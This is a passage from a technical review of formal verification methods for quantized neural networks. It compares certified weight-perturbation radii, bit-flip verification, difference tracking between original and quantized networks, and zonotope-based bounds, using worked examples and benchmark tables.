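A network can fail when all its layers change at once, even if each change is within the radius certified for that layer alone. In the six-weight network at (1, 0.5), the closed form gives a lowest margin of 0.335 − 2.7d when only the first layer changes and 0.335 − 0.55d when only the output layer does, so the certified radii are 0.124 and 0.609. At d = 0.12, the network passes when either layer changes alone, but the lowest margin is −0.055 when both change.

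### Certified radii and real half-steps

Weng and colleagues report certified radii for the last four layers of fully connected 10-layer networks, perturbing one layer at a time. They used images of handwritten digits, clothing (MNIST-Fashion), house numbers (SVHN) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). For comparison, they ran an attack that changes a layer's weights until chosen images are mislabeled while most other images keep their labels. The attack lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 6.5 percentage points.

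| | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius, MNIST | 0.000002 | 0.000026 | 0.0003 | 0.0083 |
| Certified radius, MNIST-Fashion | 0.000002 | 0.000024 | 0.00033 | 0.0117 |
| Certified radius, SVHN | 0.000004 | 0.000056 | 0.0008 | 0.035 |
| Certified radius, CIFAR-10 | 0.000004 | 0.00005 | 0.0007 | 0.027 |
| Largest weight change by the attack, range over the four | 0.023–0.042 | 0.027–0.048 | 0.035–0.056 | 0.073–0.15 |

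For weights between −1 and 1 and a step of 2^(1−b), the half-step at b bits is 2^(−b), or 0.0039 at 8 bits and 0.0625 at 4 bits. The 8-bit half-step fits inside the certified radius at layer 10 for all four networks. It is 5 to 13 times the radius at layer 9 and about a thousand to two thousand times the radius at layer 7. The 4-bit half-step is too large at every layer in all four networks. Certifying layer 7 alone would require 18 or 19 bits per weight.

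These figures depend on the assumed range. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.1 and the scale adapts to it, the half-steps shrink to about 0.0004 for 8 bits and 0.007 for 4 bits. Then 4 bits would pass at layer 10, and 8 bits would pass at layer 9 for two of the four networks. Layer 7 would still fail by a factor of about 100 to 200.

Comparing the certified radii with the changes the attack needed helps show how much of this is real fragility. The bound is exact at layer 10, because no ReLU follows and each class has its own weights, so the scores can move as far as the formula allows. The attack's changes there are three to nine times the certified radius, which is plausible for an attack that must work on several images and does not minimize the change. At layer 7 they are between about 6,000 and 21,000 times the certified radius. From layer 10 to layer 7, the attack's changes shrink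 only by a factor of 1.7 to 4.4, while the certified radii shrink by a factor of 4,000 to 9,000.

Weng and colleagues attribute the falling radii to bounds that loosen with each further layer, but they also conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable. The attack only mildly supports the vulnerability claim. Unless the attack becomes far less efficient in earlier layers, most of the decline comes from the bounds. From layer 9 down to layer 7, the radius shrinks by a factor of 11 to 14 with each extra layer, a geometric decline that is expected from the radius formula. If that rate continued, the radius at layer 1 would be around 10^(−12), finer than the rounding that 32-bit storage already applies to most weights.

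The radii can still guide rounding, and Weng and colleagues used them in a quantization scheme to limit how far each layer's weights may move. But for a deep network, the radii don't certify that the whole network survives 8-bit quantization, let alone 4-bit.

### Weights that may be positive or negative

Later work extended linear bounds to networks in which all parameters are intervals. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses such bounds to enclose every set of weights that training could produce if someone altered, removed or replaced some of the training data. The resulting parameter box has the same form as a rounding box, so the same methods apply to both. The paper's basic method is endpoint propagation, in which each interval operation takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary one.

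They also adapt CROWN, a standard verifier that propagates linear bounds backwards through a network. To bound a score from below, CROWN multiplies the lower line of a ReLU by a positive coefficient and the upper line by a negative one. When the weights are intervals, a coefficient's interval can span zero, and then neither line is valid for all its values. Sosnin and colleagues therefore let the coefficients of the linear bounds be intervals and evaluate the final expression with interval arithmetic. This is sound, but it loses some of the cancellation that makes linear bounds useful.

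This obstacle is common in quantization. The interval w ± d spans zero when |w| < d, and if d is half a step, the weights that meet this condition are the ones that round to zero. Suppose a layer's weights follow a bell curve and the largest lies 3.5 standard deviations from zero. Then about one weight in a hundred has an ambiguous sign at 8 bits, and about one in five at 4 bits. The linear bounds are therefore weakest at low bit widths, where a certificate would be most informative.

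When only one weight is uncertain, it is easy to treat the positive and negative parts of its interval as two separate cases. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a tool called BFAVerifier. The paper studies attackers who flip bits in the memory that holds a quantized network's weights, for example by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of a memory chip. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight can turn 85 into −43, a change of 128 steps, or 256 half-steps. The other weights stay fixed, so the box of possible weights is very long in one direction and has no width in any other.

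For each parameter in turn, BFAVerifier computes the range of values that up to four bit flips can reach and splits it at zero. It then bounds the weight and the ReLU in front of it as a single function, which gives a tighter bound than bounding the ReLU first and then multiplying. If the proof fails, the tool cuts the range in half and tries again on each part. Any parameters still unproven go to an exact solver, which either proves them safe or finds a flip and an input that change the decision.

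In the experiments, treating a weight as an interval lost almost no precision when only that weight varied. As a baseline, the researchers verified each flipped network separately, using the same kind of linear bounds. Allowing up to four flips in an 8-bit parameter gives 162 networks to verify. In the hardest 8-bit setting, both methods proved the same 95.11% of the sampled parameters safe. The interval method proved another 0.11%, and the baseline proved no others. Over all the 8-bit networks, the interval method took 14.8 GPU hours and the baseline took 488.2. The small loss with one weight suggests that the losses in a rounding box come from having thousands of uncertain weights at once. Splitting at zero doesn't fix this, because k weights of ambiguous sign produce 2^k cases.

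BFAVerifier settled all 2,160 tasks on small digit classifiers, though often by finding a successful attack rather than proving that none exists. With 8-bit weights, a fixed input and a single bit flip, it proved that no attack exists in 51 of 120 tasks and found one in the other 69. For a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, it settled 306 of 360 tasks within the one-hour limit per task. One task on a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons took about 14 hours. The researchers leave attacks on two parameters at once to future work. The network with five hidden layers has about 130,000 parameters, and therefore more than eight billion pairs.

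### Boxes with sides of different lengths

A single radius for all weights describes a network's tolerance only crudely, because some weights can change a lot with little effect on the output while others must stay almost where they are. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) give every parameter its own lower and upper limit and search for the largest box on which interval bounds still prove a stated requirement. They apply this to fine-tuning, where clamping each parameter to its interval preserves the guarantee whatever later training does. Rounding is also an update, so if every rounded weight lies inside its interval, the certificate covers the quantized network. Checking this takes one comparison per weight.

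They set up the search as a constrained optimization. Let T be the box, |T| its size, B(T) the interval bound on the average loss over a set of examples, and δ the permitted loss. The method looks for a saddle point of

|T| + λ (δ − B(T)), with λ ≥ 0

by alternating gradient steps on the limits of the box and on λ, which acts as a price for violating the requirement. This works because interval bounds are differentiable in the ends of the intervals. Accuracy itself is not differentiable, so the search uses the average probability of the correct class instead. A final check then certifies the minimum accuracy over the finished box.

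Hoeffding's inequality can extend the certificate statistically beyond the listed examples. Given N held-out examples drawn independently from the distribution of interest, the expected error is at most the bound on the sample's average error plus √(ln(1/β) / 2N), where β is the permitted probability that the guarantee is wrong. For 10,000 examples and β = 0.01, this adds 1.5 percentage points to the error bound. These examples must not have influenced the choice of the box.

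A larger box is not always more useful. In one run by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that left the most room for learning the next task had appeared early. The optimizer was increasing the volume through weights that hardly matter, while leaving very little room for the weights that matter most. The team now saves boxes during optimization and chooses among them.

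This would be a more serious problem for quantization than for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can leave a weight where it is, while quantization has to put every weight on a grid point. An interval at least one step wide always contains a grid point, but a narrower one may not. If even one weight's interval contains none, the quantized network falls outside the certificate.

Interval bounds again loosen with the depth and width of the network, and uncertainty in the early layers passes through all the later ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that this can effectively freeze the early layers. In their experiment with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, they trained the whole network on the first task and then updated only the final linear layer. A box that covers only that layer could certify quantizing it, but not the rest of the network.

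### A single-number test for equilibrium networks

For one unusual architecture, the effect of rounding does not build up from layer to layer. An equilibrium network has a single layer that feeds back into itself, and its output comes from the state z at which it settles. With ReLU, this state satisfies

z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b)

where x is the input. Such a network can fail more drastically than an ordinary one, because after rounding it may have no settled state, or the solver may never reach it. In monotone operator equilibrium networks, one number rules this out. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of I − W, where I is the identity matrix. If m is positive, there is exactly one settled state for every input, and a standard iteration converges to it.

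Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, show how far rounding can reduce m. If rounding changes W by ΔW, and ‖ΔW‖ is the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch a vector, then for every vector v of length 1

vᵀ(I − W − ΔW)v ≥ m − ‖ΔW‖

The new m is therefore at least m − ‖ΔW‖, so the whole test is whether ‖ΔW‖ < m. The test covers all inputs, and when it passes, the settled state moves by at most ‖ΔW‖ / (m − ‖ΔW‖) times its original size.

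They tried the test on a digit classifier with 100 hidden units, 98.22% accuracy and m = 0.227. At 3 and 4 bits, ‖ΔW‖ was 5.36 and 2.66 times m, and the iteration diverged. At 5 bits the ratio was 1.25, so the network failed the test, yet the iteration converged. The true value of m after rounding was 0.045, still positive. The test is sufficient but not necessary, and in this experiment it was too strict by about one bit. Quantization-aware training produced a 4-bit network whose iteration converged, but with m of only 0.006.

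This test uses the actual change in the weights. A proof for the whole box would have to use the largest ‖ΔW‖ that rounding could cause, which is the number of hidden units times the half-step. For weights between −1 and 1, that is 100 × 0.0039 = 0.39 at 8 bits. This is too large for m = 0.227, so the box proof would need 9 bits. The measured ‖ΔW‖ at 8 bits was 0.035, less than a tenth of the worst case.

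Passing the test does not prove that the network keeps its decisions. At 8 bits, the bound allows the settled state to move by 18% of its size. To certify the predicted class, one would still have to bound how much this movement changes the scores. On 2,560 test inputs at four bit widths from 6 to 16, with the input weights and biases also quantized, the actual movement was 3 to 10 times smaller than the bound.

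### When a box proof is worth its looseness

The case for a box proof is strongest when nobody knows yet how the weights will be rounded, as when a developer publishes the original weights and leaves the conversion to others. From the certified radius, they can tell in advance which conversions are safe at the certified inputs. Rounding to nearest moves a weight by at most half a step, but some methods choose either neighbouring grid point, at random or to preserve a layer's output, and can move it by almost a full step. At (1, 0.5), the six-weight network's radius of 0.103 covers every round-to-nearest conversion with a step of up to 0.206, and every conversion that picks either neighbour with a step of up to 0.103. Methods like GPTQ can move weights further, so the user measures the largest change after conversion and compares it with the radius.

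A box proof also makes sense when one certificate has to cover many formats. A certified radius holds for every finer step, so a proof at 6 bits extends to 8 and 10 bits if the range is the same. Proofs about individual quantized networks do not carry over, because a property can hold at one bit width and fail at a higher one.

The case for bounding all networks within half a rounding step is much weaker when there is a single known format. Once the quantized weights exist, each is a fixed number rather than an interval, and a verifier can check that network directly. For the six-weight network with a step of 0.125, the box calculation gives −0.063 and the proof fails, while the direct check gives 0.155 and the proof succeeds. The box calculation still takes little enough compute to try first, and its failure is no evidence against the network about to be deployed.

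## Bounding the difference between the original and the quantized network

Once the weights have their final rounded values, a proof of an error bound can use the exact change in each one. Most methods in this area carry a bound on the difference between the two networks from layer to layer. Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the two ranges is also sound, but the resulting bound is usually very loose.

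### Why subtracting two ranges is loose

Over its input box, the original six-weight network has a margin in [0.141, 0.529], and the version quantized with step 0.25 has a margin in [−0.131, 0.256]. The quantized margin minus the original one therefore lies between −0.131 − 0.529 and 0.256 − 0.141, or in [−0.660, 0.115]. The true range of this difference is [−0.309, −0.236].

The lower end, −0.660, is the quantized network's lowest margin, at (0.9, 0.6), minus the original's highest, at (1.1, 0.4). This combination never occurs because both networks always receive the same input, but interval subtraction doesn't take that into account.

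The width of the subtracted range is the sum of the two separate widths, here 0.388 + 0.388 = 0.776. A finer rounding step does not reduce this width, which comes mostly from how much the outputs vary over the input region. Even for two identical copies of the original network, whose difference is zero everywhere, subtraction gives [−0.388, 0.388].

### Carrying the difference through a layer

Let a be the activations that enter a layer of the original network, and a + δ the corresponding activations in the quantized network. The layer has weights W and biases b before quantization, and Ŵ and b̂ after it. The two sums then differ by

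(Ŵ(a + δ) + b̂) − (Wa + b) = Ŵδ + (Ŵ − W)a + (b̂ − b)

The new difference is exactly the quantized weights times the old difference, plus the weight change times the original activation, plus the change in bias. The large term Wa, which appears in both networks, cancels before any interval arithmetic. The remaining terms are small if the weight changes are small.

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, and it never enlarges the gap between two numbers. So if a neuron's sum is y in the original network and y + δ in the quantized one, the difference after ReLU lies between 0 and δ. Suppose y lies in [−0.2, 0.3] and δ in [0.02, 0.05]. The difference after ReLU is then in [0, 0.05]. Bounding the two networks' outputs separately and subtracting the ranges would give [0, 0.35] − [0, 0.3] = [−0.3, 0.35], which is 13 times as wide. The difference is still δ if both sums are always positive, and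 zero if both are always negative.

For the six-weight network with step 0.25, the calculation starts from a difference of zero at the inputs. The weights into h1 both fall by 0.1, so the difference in h1 is −0.1 x1 − 0.1 x2, which lies in [−0.17, −0.13]. The weights into h2 rise by 0.05 and 0.1, so the difference in h2 lies in [0.085, 0.115]. All sums stay positive, and the ReLUs change nothing. In the output layer, the quantized weights are 1 and −0.75, and the weight changes are −0.1 and −0.05:

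1 · [−0.17, −0.13] − 0.75 · [0.085, 0.115] = [−0.256, −0.194]

−0.1 · [0.30, 0.50] − 0.05 · [0.03, 0.27] = [−0.064, −0.032]

Adding the unrounded values gives [−0.320, −0.225], a range about an eighth as wide as the one from subtraction. Both endpoints are negative, which proves that quantization lowers the margin at every input in the box.

Interval arithmetic still treats h1 and h2 as independent, although they depend on the same inputs. Linear bounds preserve this dependence by expressing the difference in the margin as a function of the inputs, −0.1825 x1 − 0.18 x2, before inserting the ranges of x1 and x2. The result is exact here because every ReLU is active.

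| Method | Difference at step 0.25 | Width | Difference at step 0.125 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting separate intervals | [−0.660, 0.115] | 0.776 | [−0.374, 0.407] | 0.782 |
| Tracked intervals | [−0.320, −0.225] | 0.095 | [−0.003, 0.036] | 0.040 |
| Tracked linear bounds | [−0.309, −0.236] | 0.073 | [0.014, 0.019] | 0.006 |

Halving the step makes the tracked bounds much narrower but leaves the subtracted bound as wide as before. At step 0.125, tracked intervals show that quantization lowers the margin by at most 0.003. The original margin is at least 0.141, so it stays positive and the decision is unchanged. Subtraction only limits the drop to 0.374, which is more than 0.141, so it can't certify the decision.

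Tracked intervals can widen with depth, much as the radius of a weight box does, because each layer multiplies the width of the incoming difference by the absolute values of the weights. After enough layers, the tracked interval can be as wide as the one obtained by subtraction.

### From rounded weights to rounded activations

Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced layer-by-layer difference tracking for neural networks in *ReluDiff* (2020). The alternative at the time was to merge both networks into one large network that outputs their difference, and run an ordinary verifier on it. According to Teuber and colleagues, merging was inefficient because approximation errors accumulated independently in the two halves. Paulsen, Wang and Wang compared their tool with two ordinary verifiers, ReluVal and DeepPoly, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

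When the bounds are too loose for a proof, *ReluDiff* splits the input region and tries again on each part. Its successor, *NeuroDiff* (2020), uses tighter convex approximations of the difference. Both tools require two networks with the same layout, which quantization preserves. They can handle weight-only quantization, but they have no rule for activations that the device rounds at every layer.

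Zhang and colleagues added such rules in their tool, QEBVerif. Three things change in full quantization.

The inputs already differ, because the quantized network receives an 8-bit input q as q/256 and the original network receives it as q/255. The difference is at most 0.004, but the tool still has to propagate it through the layers.

Rounding an activation adds an error of up to half an activation step, so the tool widens the interval for each hidden neuron's difference by that amount at each end. In the six-weight network, rounding the hidden activations to multiples of 0.25 would add 0.125 at each end of both hidden intervals. With output weights of 1 and −0.75, this would widen the output interval by 0.219 at each end, from [−0.320, −0.225] to about [−0.54, −0.01], making the tracked interval more than five times as wide. With an activation step of 1/64, the output interval would widen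 by only 0.014 at each end.

Clipping puts a ceiling on the quantized activations but not on the original ones. Suppose the ceiling is 4, the original activation lies in [3, 6], and the two sums differ by at most 0.1. When the original activation is 6, the quantized one is clipped to 4, so the difference after clipping (quantized minus original) lies in [−2, 0.1]. An original neuron can be always active, always inactive, or possibly either, while the ceiling gives a quantized neuron six possible patterns. QEBVerif therefore needs rules for 18 combinations, where the earlier tools needed nine.

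QEBVerif has an interval version and a linear version. The interval version follows the recursion above. For each hidden neuron, it also computes the range given by subtracting the two networks' intervals and keeps only the overlap, so its bound at that neuron is never looser than the one from subtraction.

The linear version bounds every neuron of both networks by linear functions of the inputs, as DeepPoly does, and subtracts these functions before inserting the input ranges, so the effect of the shared input can cancel. However, each rounding shifts the functions up or down by an extra half step, which later layers can magnify. The linear version also doesn't use one layer's difference bounds to compute the next layer's, so tight bounds in one layer don't tighten those in the next.

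Either version can give the tighter bounds. On Zhang and colleagues' toy network, the interval version bounds the error by [−0.245, 0.118] and the linear version by [−0.197, 0.205]. The linear bounds are tighter at the hidden neurons but slightly wider at the output. Because both are sound, their overlap, [−0.197, 0.118], is also a valid bound, and it is narrower than either.

### What QEBVerif could prove

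Zhang and colleagues tested QEBVerif on one of the ACAS Xu networks, a benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance. The network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The input regions were boxes around five points, with radii from 3 to 26 on the 8-bit input scale. For each box, they tried to prove that quantization changes the score of the predicted class by less than 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The five points and five thresholds give 25 tasks for each radius and bit width.

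| Bits | Version | Radius 3 | Radius 6 | Radius 13 | Radius 19 | Radius 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Interval | 15 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Interval | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Linear | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | Interval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Linear | 24 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | Interval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Linear | 25 | 22 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

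Plain subtraction proved as many tasks as interval tracking in every cell. With six hidden layers, interval tracking no longer had an advantage. At 10 bits and radius 3, both methods gave an average width of 3.67, while the linear version gave 0.01.

At 4 bits the order reverses. At radius 3 the linear version's average width was 145.7, against 0.70 for the interval version. Zhang and colleagues attribute the linear version's failure to large rounding errors that each layer adds and the next one magnifies. More surprisingly, the interval version did better at 4 bits than at 10. This is probably because a coarse grid rounds a narrow range of sums to a single value, so the computed range of the quantized network collapses, whereas on a fine grid it stays spread out.

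The bounds are very wide at large radii. At radius 26, their average width is 187 to 190 with subtraction at every bit width, and 210 with the linear version at 8 bits. The five proofs by the 8-bit linear version at this radius must come from boxes with far narrower bounds than the average. Most of this width has little to do with quantization. The ceiling keeps every hidden activation of the quantized network below about 4, while the computed bounds on the original network have no ceiling and can grow from layer to layer.

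For digit images, the researchers used five MNIST networks of different sizes. Each network had 150 tasks, pairing each of 30 images, at a radius of 3 grey levels, with error bounds of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The table gives the average width of the error interval at 8 bits, with the number of tasks proved in brackets.

| Hidden layers | Subtraction | Interval version | Linear version |
|---|---|---|---|
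| 1 of 100 neurons | 7.95 (64) | 0.89 (135) | 1.02 (136) |
| 2 of 100 | 24.58 (0) | 5.99 (66) | 2.14 (108) |
| 3 of 100 | 55.42 (0) | 40.84 (0) | 3.48 (86) |
| 2 of 512 | 32.43 (1) | 8.99 (50) | 2.39 (128) |
| 4 of 1,024 | 226.1 (0) | 226.1 (0) | 6.20 (27) |

Depth loosens the bounds more than layer width does. With one hidden layer, interval tracking cuts the subtracted width by a factor of nine and is slightly tighter than the linear version. With three layers it cuts that width by only about a quarter, and with four very wide layers there is no reduction. The linear version does far better on these deeper networks, but it proves only 27 of 150 tasks on the largest network, which has about four million parameters. Quantizing that network to 8 bits did not visibly harm its test accuracy, which was 97.97% before and 98.01% after.

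The result for the largest network also depends on how small the region is. When the radius doubles from 3 to 6 grey levels, the linear version's average width grows from 6.20 to 263.4, and that version proves nothing.

If QEBVerif's difference analysis can't prove a task, the tool passes it to an exact solver. On a benchmark that left out the largest network and the largest radii, the linear version of the analysis proved 60% of the tasks by itself. With the solver, QEBVerif settled 89%.

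### Differential zonotopes

Teuber and colleagues propagate three zonotopes through the layers, one for each network and one for the difference. The difference zonotope starts at zero. For weighted sums, they use the same identity as before, with zonotopes in place of intervals. The three zonotopes share noise terms, so each term's effect on one network stays linked to its effect on the other network and on the difference.

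The gain is largest at ReLUs whose input can have either sign. An ordinary zonotope encloses the ReLU graph between two parallel lines and adds a noise term to cover the gap between them. For an input in [−1, 1], that term has size 0.25. Analyzing each network separately gives two independent terms, which add up to an uncertainty of ±0.5 in the difference.

The difference zonotope uses the fact that the difference after the activation lies between 0 and the difference before it, so its noise term is half the largest possible difference. If the two sums never differ by more than 0.02, the term has size 0.01, compared with 0.5 in the separate approach. If 50 such neurons feed an output through weights of size 0.1, they add ±2.5 to the final error bound with the separate approach and ±0.05 with the difference zonotope.

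This rule applies when the neuron is unstable in both networks. In each network, a neuron is always active, always inactive or unstable, which gives nine combinations. Six of them need no new approximation for the difference. The other three need a new noise term. When the neuron is unstable in one network but always active in the other, the size of that term depends on the neuron's own range.

Teuber and colleagues tested their tool, VeryDiff, on pairs of original and pruned networks. On the MNIST benchmarks, VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many error bounds with the difference zonotope as without it. It also completed more proofs than NeuroDiff, 169 to 121 on ACAS Xu and 457 to 410 on MNIST. Where both tools succeeded, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 43 on ACAS Xu and 4.5 on MNIST.

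α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier that doesn't track differences, proved 121 bounds on ACAS Xu, compared with VeryDiff's 150, and 175 on MNIST, compared with VeryDiff's 352. It found more counterexamples than VeryDiff on MNIST, 110 to 62, probably because of its built-in attacks.

These results should carry over at least partly to weight-only quantization, which also changes the weights but keeps the network's layout. But Teuber and colleagues warn that the speedup can shrink when the weight differences are larger or when errors accumulate over many ReLUs. Pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged, while rounding changes nearly all of them slightly, and the experiments don't show which is harder to verify.

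Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, apply the technique to a single network that receives two slightly different inputs. Their method handles networks with one layer of 500 ReLUs, or six layers of 50, whereas the previous method handled at most 15 ReLUs in total. They also note that without shared noise terms, the bound on the difference is no tighter than the one from subtraction.

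### Rounding and clipping in one step

Debbas and colleagues developed zonotope rules for full quantization. In a quantized network, the device rounds each hidden sum to an integer, then replaces negative results with 0 and results above a ceiling C with C. A zonotope can't represent this staircase function, so the rules enclose it in a sloping strip.

It would be possible to approximate the rounding first and the clipping afterwards. This adds two noise terms per neuron, and the clipping rule has to work with a range that the rounding rule has already widened. Debbas and colleagues enclose the whole staircase in a single strip with one noise term:

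y lies between λx + μ − e and λx + μ + e

The slope λ, the offset μ and the half-height e depend on where the range [l, u] of the sum x lies:

- If all of it rounds to a single value, or lies in a clipped region, the output is a constant and e = 0.
- If it crosses at least one jump without going beyond either end of the staircase, then λ = 1, μ = 0 and e = 1/2.
- If it extends below the staircase but not above it, the slope is r / (r − l − 1/2), where r is the rounded value of u. The strip touches the staircase at the left end of the range and at the last jump.
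- Similar formulas cover ranges that extend above the staircase, or beyond both ends.

For a sum in [−2, 2.2] with a high ceiling, r = 2, so λ = 2/3.5 = 0.571 and the half-height is 0.714. Applying the standard rules for rounding and then ReLU gives 0.909. Debbas and colleagues prove that their strip is the narrowest possible in every case.

They also have a tighter version that uses constrained zonotopes, which add linear inequalities to the noise terms. For each unstable neuron in the quantized network, two inequalities keep the output between the lowest and highest values it can take, and two more similarly constrain each unstable ReLU in the original. The final bounds then require solving two linear programs per output. A fuller set of inequalities barely changed the widths and took considerably longer.

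For the final step, however, the method returns to subtraction. It carries a zonotope through each network separately, with no shared noise terms, and subtracts one from the other at the end. If m_j are the coefficients of the original network's output and m̂_j those of the quantized one, the difference has the radius

Σ |m̂_j| + Σ |m_j|

This is the sum of the two separate radii, so the bound is the same as subtracting the two output ranges. The inequalities don't change this, because each involves the noise terms of only one network. The improvement over simple subtraction comes entirely from tighter ranges for the individual networks.

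Debbas and colleagues also tried sharing the noise terms of the inputs, but the average width barely changed, from 361.11 to 361.18. The widest bounds dominate this average, so it is a poor measure of the effect on small regions. Still, the result is plausible because the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, and most of the noise terms come from the hundreds of unstable neurons. Getting a benefit like that of differential zonotopes would require a rule for the difference at each of those neurons. Debbas and colleagues cite differential zonotopes but don't combine them with their rounding step.

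### Where the older method still wins

The comparison covers ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, with boxes around a single input point. The baseline is the linear version of QEBVerif, without its exact solver. The table gives the width of the error interval, averaged over all outputs, networks and bit widths. These averages aren't comparable with those in the ACAS Xu experiment above, which used only the predicted class of one network and averaged over five input points.

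| Radius | Plain zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Constrained zonotopes are tighter and faster than QEBVerif at radii 3 and 6. QEBVerif is tighter from radius 13 on, and slightly faster at radius 26. From radius 3 to radius 26, the average time rises from 94 to 691 milliseconds for constrained zonotopes and from 422 to 660 milliseconds for QEBVerif. Plain zonotopes are less precise than constrained ones but take only a few milliseconds, and their average bounds are still tighter than QEBVerif's at the two smallest radii.

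The advantage of constrained zonotopes over QEBVerif at small radii comes mainly from the lowest bit width. At radius 6 and 6 bits, constrained zonotopes give an average width of 5.1, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif. At 8 bits the widths are 5.1 and 7.6, and at 10 bits QEBVerif is tighter, at 2.8 compared with 3.7. The 6-bit networks account for about 95% of the total gap at this radius.

This pattern fits the way the two methods work. In a small region, each network's output varies little, so subtracting the ranges loosens the bound only slightly. At 6 bits, QEBVerif's linear functions are still affected by the large rounding errors that made them useless at 4 bits. Larger regions widen the output ranges of both networks, and subtracting the ranges adds their widths. Finer quantization doesn't reduce this looseness. At radius 19, the widths from both zonotope methods change by less than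 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, and only QEBVerif's bounds improve.

Debbas and colleagues suggest choosing between the two methods according to the setting. Running both and taking the overlap of their bounds would be simpler, since each takes less than a second on these networks.

### Are the bounds small enough to support a decision?

On ACAS Xu at 8 bits and radius 3, subtraction gives an average width of 3.57, the sum of the widths of the two networks' computed output ranges. The linear version's error interval has an average width of 0.01, less than a hundredth of that. An error that small can only affect decisions that were nearly tied. At radius 26, the error interval is wider than the one from subtraction, so it gives no information about the effect of quantization.

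A user could cover a large region with small boxes. A box of radius 26 has 53 possible values per input and a box of radius 3 has 7, so covering the larger box takes 8 small ranges per input, or 8^5 = 32,768 small boxes for five inputs. At 1.1 seconds each, they would take about ten hours on one machine, and some may still fail. For an image with 784 pixels, splitting each pixel's range in two would give 2^784 boxes.

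The constrained zonotope bounds are less useful for decisions than their lead at small radii suggests. An interval must be at most 0.8 wide to prove that the error is below 0.4, the loosest bound in QEBVerif's ACAS Xu tasks. At radius 3, the intervals are 1.4 wide on average, too wide to prove even that, though those for individual outputs and networks may be narrower.

On digit images, the error bounds of 1 to 8 are large for scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. By the 2e argument, an error bound of 1 on every score guarantees the same class wherever the original's confidence is at least 0.88. A bound of 2 requires a confidence of 0.982, a bound of 4 requires 0.9997, and a bound of 8 about 0.9999999. On the largest network, the linear version proved only 27 tasks for 30 images, so it couldn't prove even a bound of 8 for at least three of them. QEBVerif also leaves the rival classes'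 scores unbounded.

Some evidence links the error to robustness. Zhang and colleagues used the exact solver to narrow down the largest error for 30 images on the smallest MNIST network. At 8 bits, the errors were generally much smaller than at 4 bits and hardly changed as the radius grew from 3 to 7, and the network stayed consistently robust. At 4 bits, the errors grew with the radius and fewer images stayed robust. They suggest using error bounds to choose a bit width. Two quantized versions of one small network are weak support for this, although one would expect larger errors to go with lower robustness.

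A tight difference bound doesn't necessarily help prove class agreement. Let m be the original network's margin and m + d the quantized network's. If we know only that m isn't negative, a proof of agreement must show that d is never negative, meaning that quantization never lowers a margin. Teuber and colleagues give a version of this argument. Their experiments are consistent with it, since difference zonotopes slowed down proofs of class agreement.

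The proof is easier if the claim covers only confident inputs. A confidence of 0.9 means a margin of at least 2.20, so the proof succeeds if quantization never lowers the margin by more than that. For such claims on the particle jet networks, difference zonotopes made VeryDiff up to 677 times faster.

Difference bounds are therefore most useful when the original network is the reference, for example when someone has already proved that it satisfies a property with some margin, or wants the quantized network to follow it closely wherever the original is confident. For proving one property of the quantized network, combining a bound on the original with a bound on the difference can be less precise than checking the quantized network directly. For the six-weight network with step 0.125, the original's lowest margin and the tracked interval together guarantee a margin of 0.138, while the direct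 check gives 0.155.

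## Proving properties of the quantized network itself

In a proof about the quantized network alone, the rounded weights are constants and only the inputs vary. If only the weights are quantized, any verifier for real-valued networks can be used, because the result is an ordinary network whose weights lie on a grid.

For the six-weight network with step 0.125, plain intervals are enough. With x1 in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [0.4, 0.6]:

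h1 lies in 0.625 · [0.9, 1.1] − 0.375 · [0.4, 0.6] = [0.3375, 0.5375]

h2 lies in −0.25 · [0.9, 1.1] + 0.875 · [0.4, 0.6] = [0.075, 0.3]

margin lies in 1.125 · [0.3375, 0.5375] − 0.75 · [0.075, 0.3] = [0.155, 0.548]

The lower end is positive, so the network decides correctly over the whole region, where the weight-box proof failed.

### Intervals in integer arithmetic

Full quantization adds operations that a verifier for real-valued networks doesn't know about. In the model that Lechner and colleagues use, a layer receives integers x_j and computes

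s = Σ w_j x_j + b

t = ⌊M · s⌋

y = max(0, min(2^N − 1, t))

The positive factor M brings the sum back to the scale of the activations, the brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down, and the last line clips the result to N bits. Adding 1/(2M) to the bias turns rounding down into rounding to nearest.

If each input range has centre μ_j and radius r_j, the range of the sum has centre Σ w_j μ_j + b and radius Σ |w_j| r_j. With constant weights, this midpoint-radius form gives exactly the same range as working with endpoints. It was looser for weight boxes because both factors in each product were uncertain.

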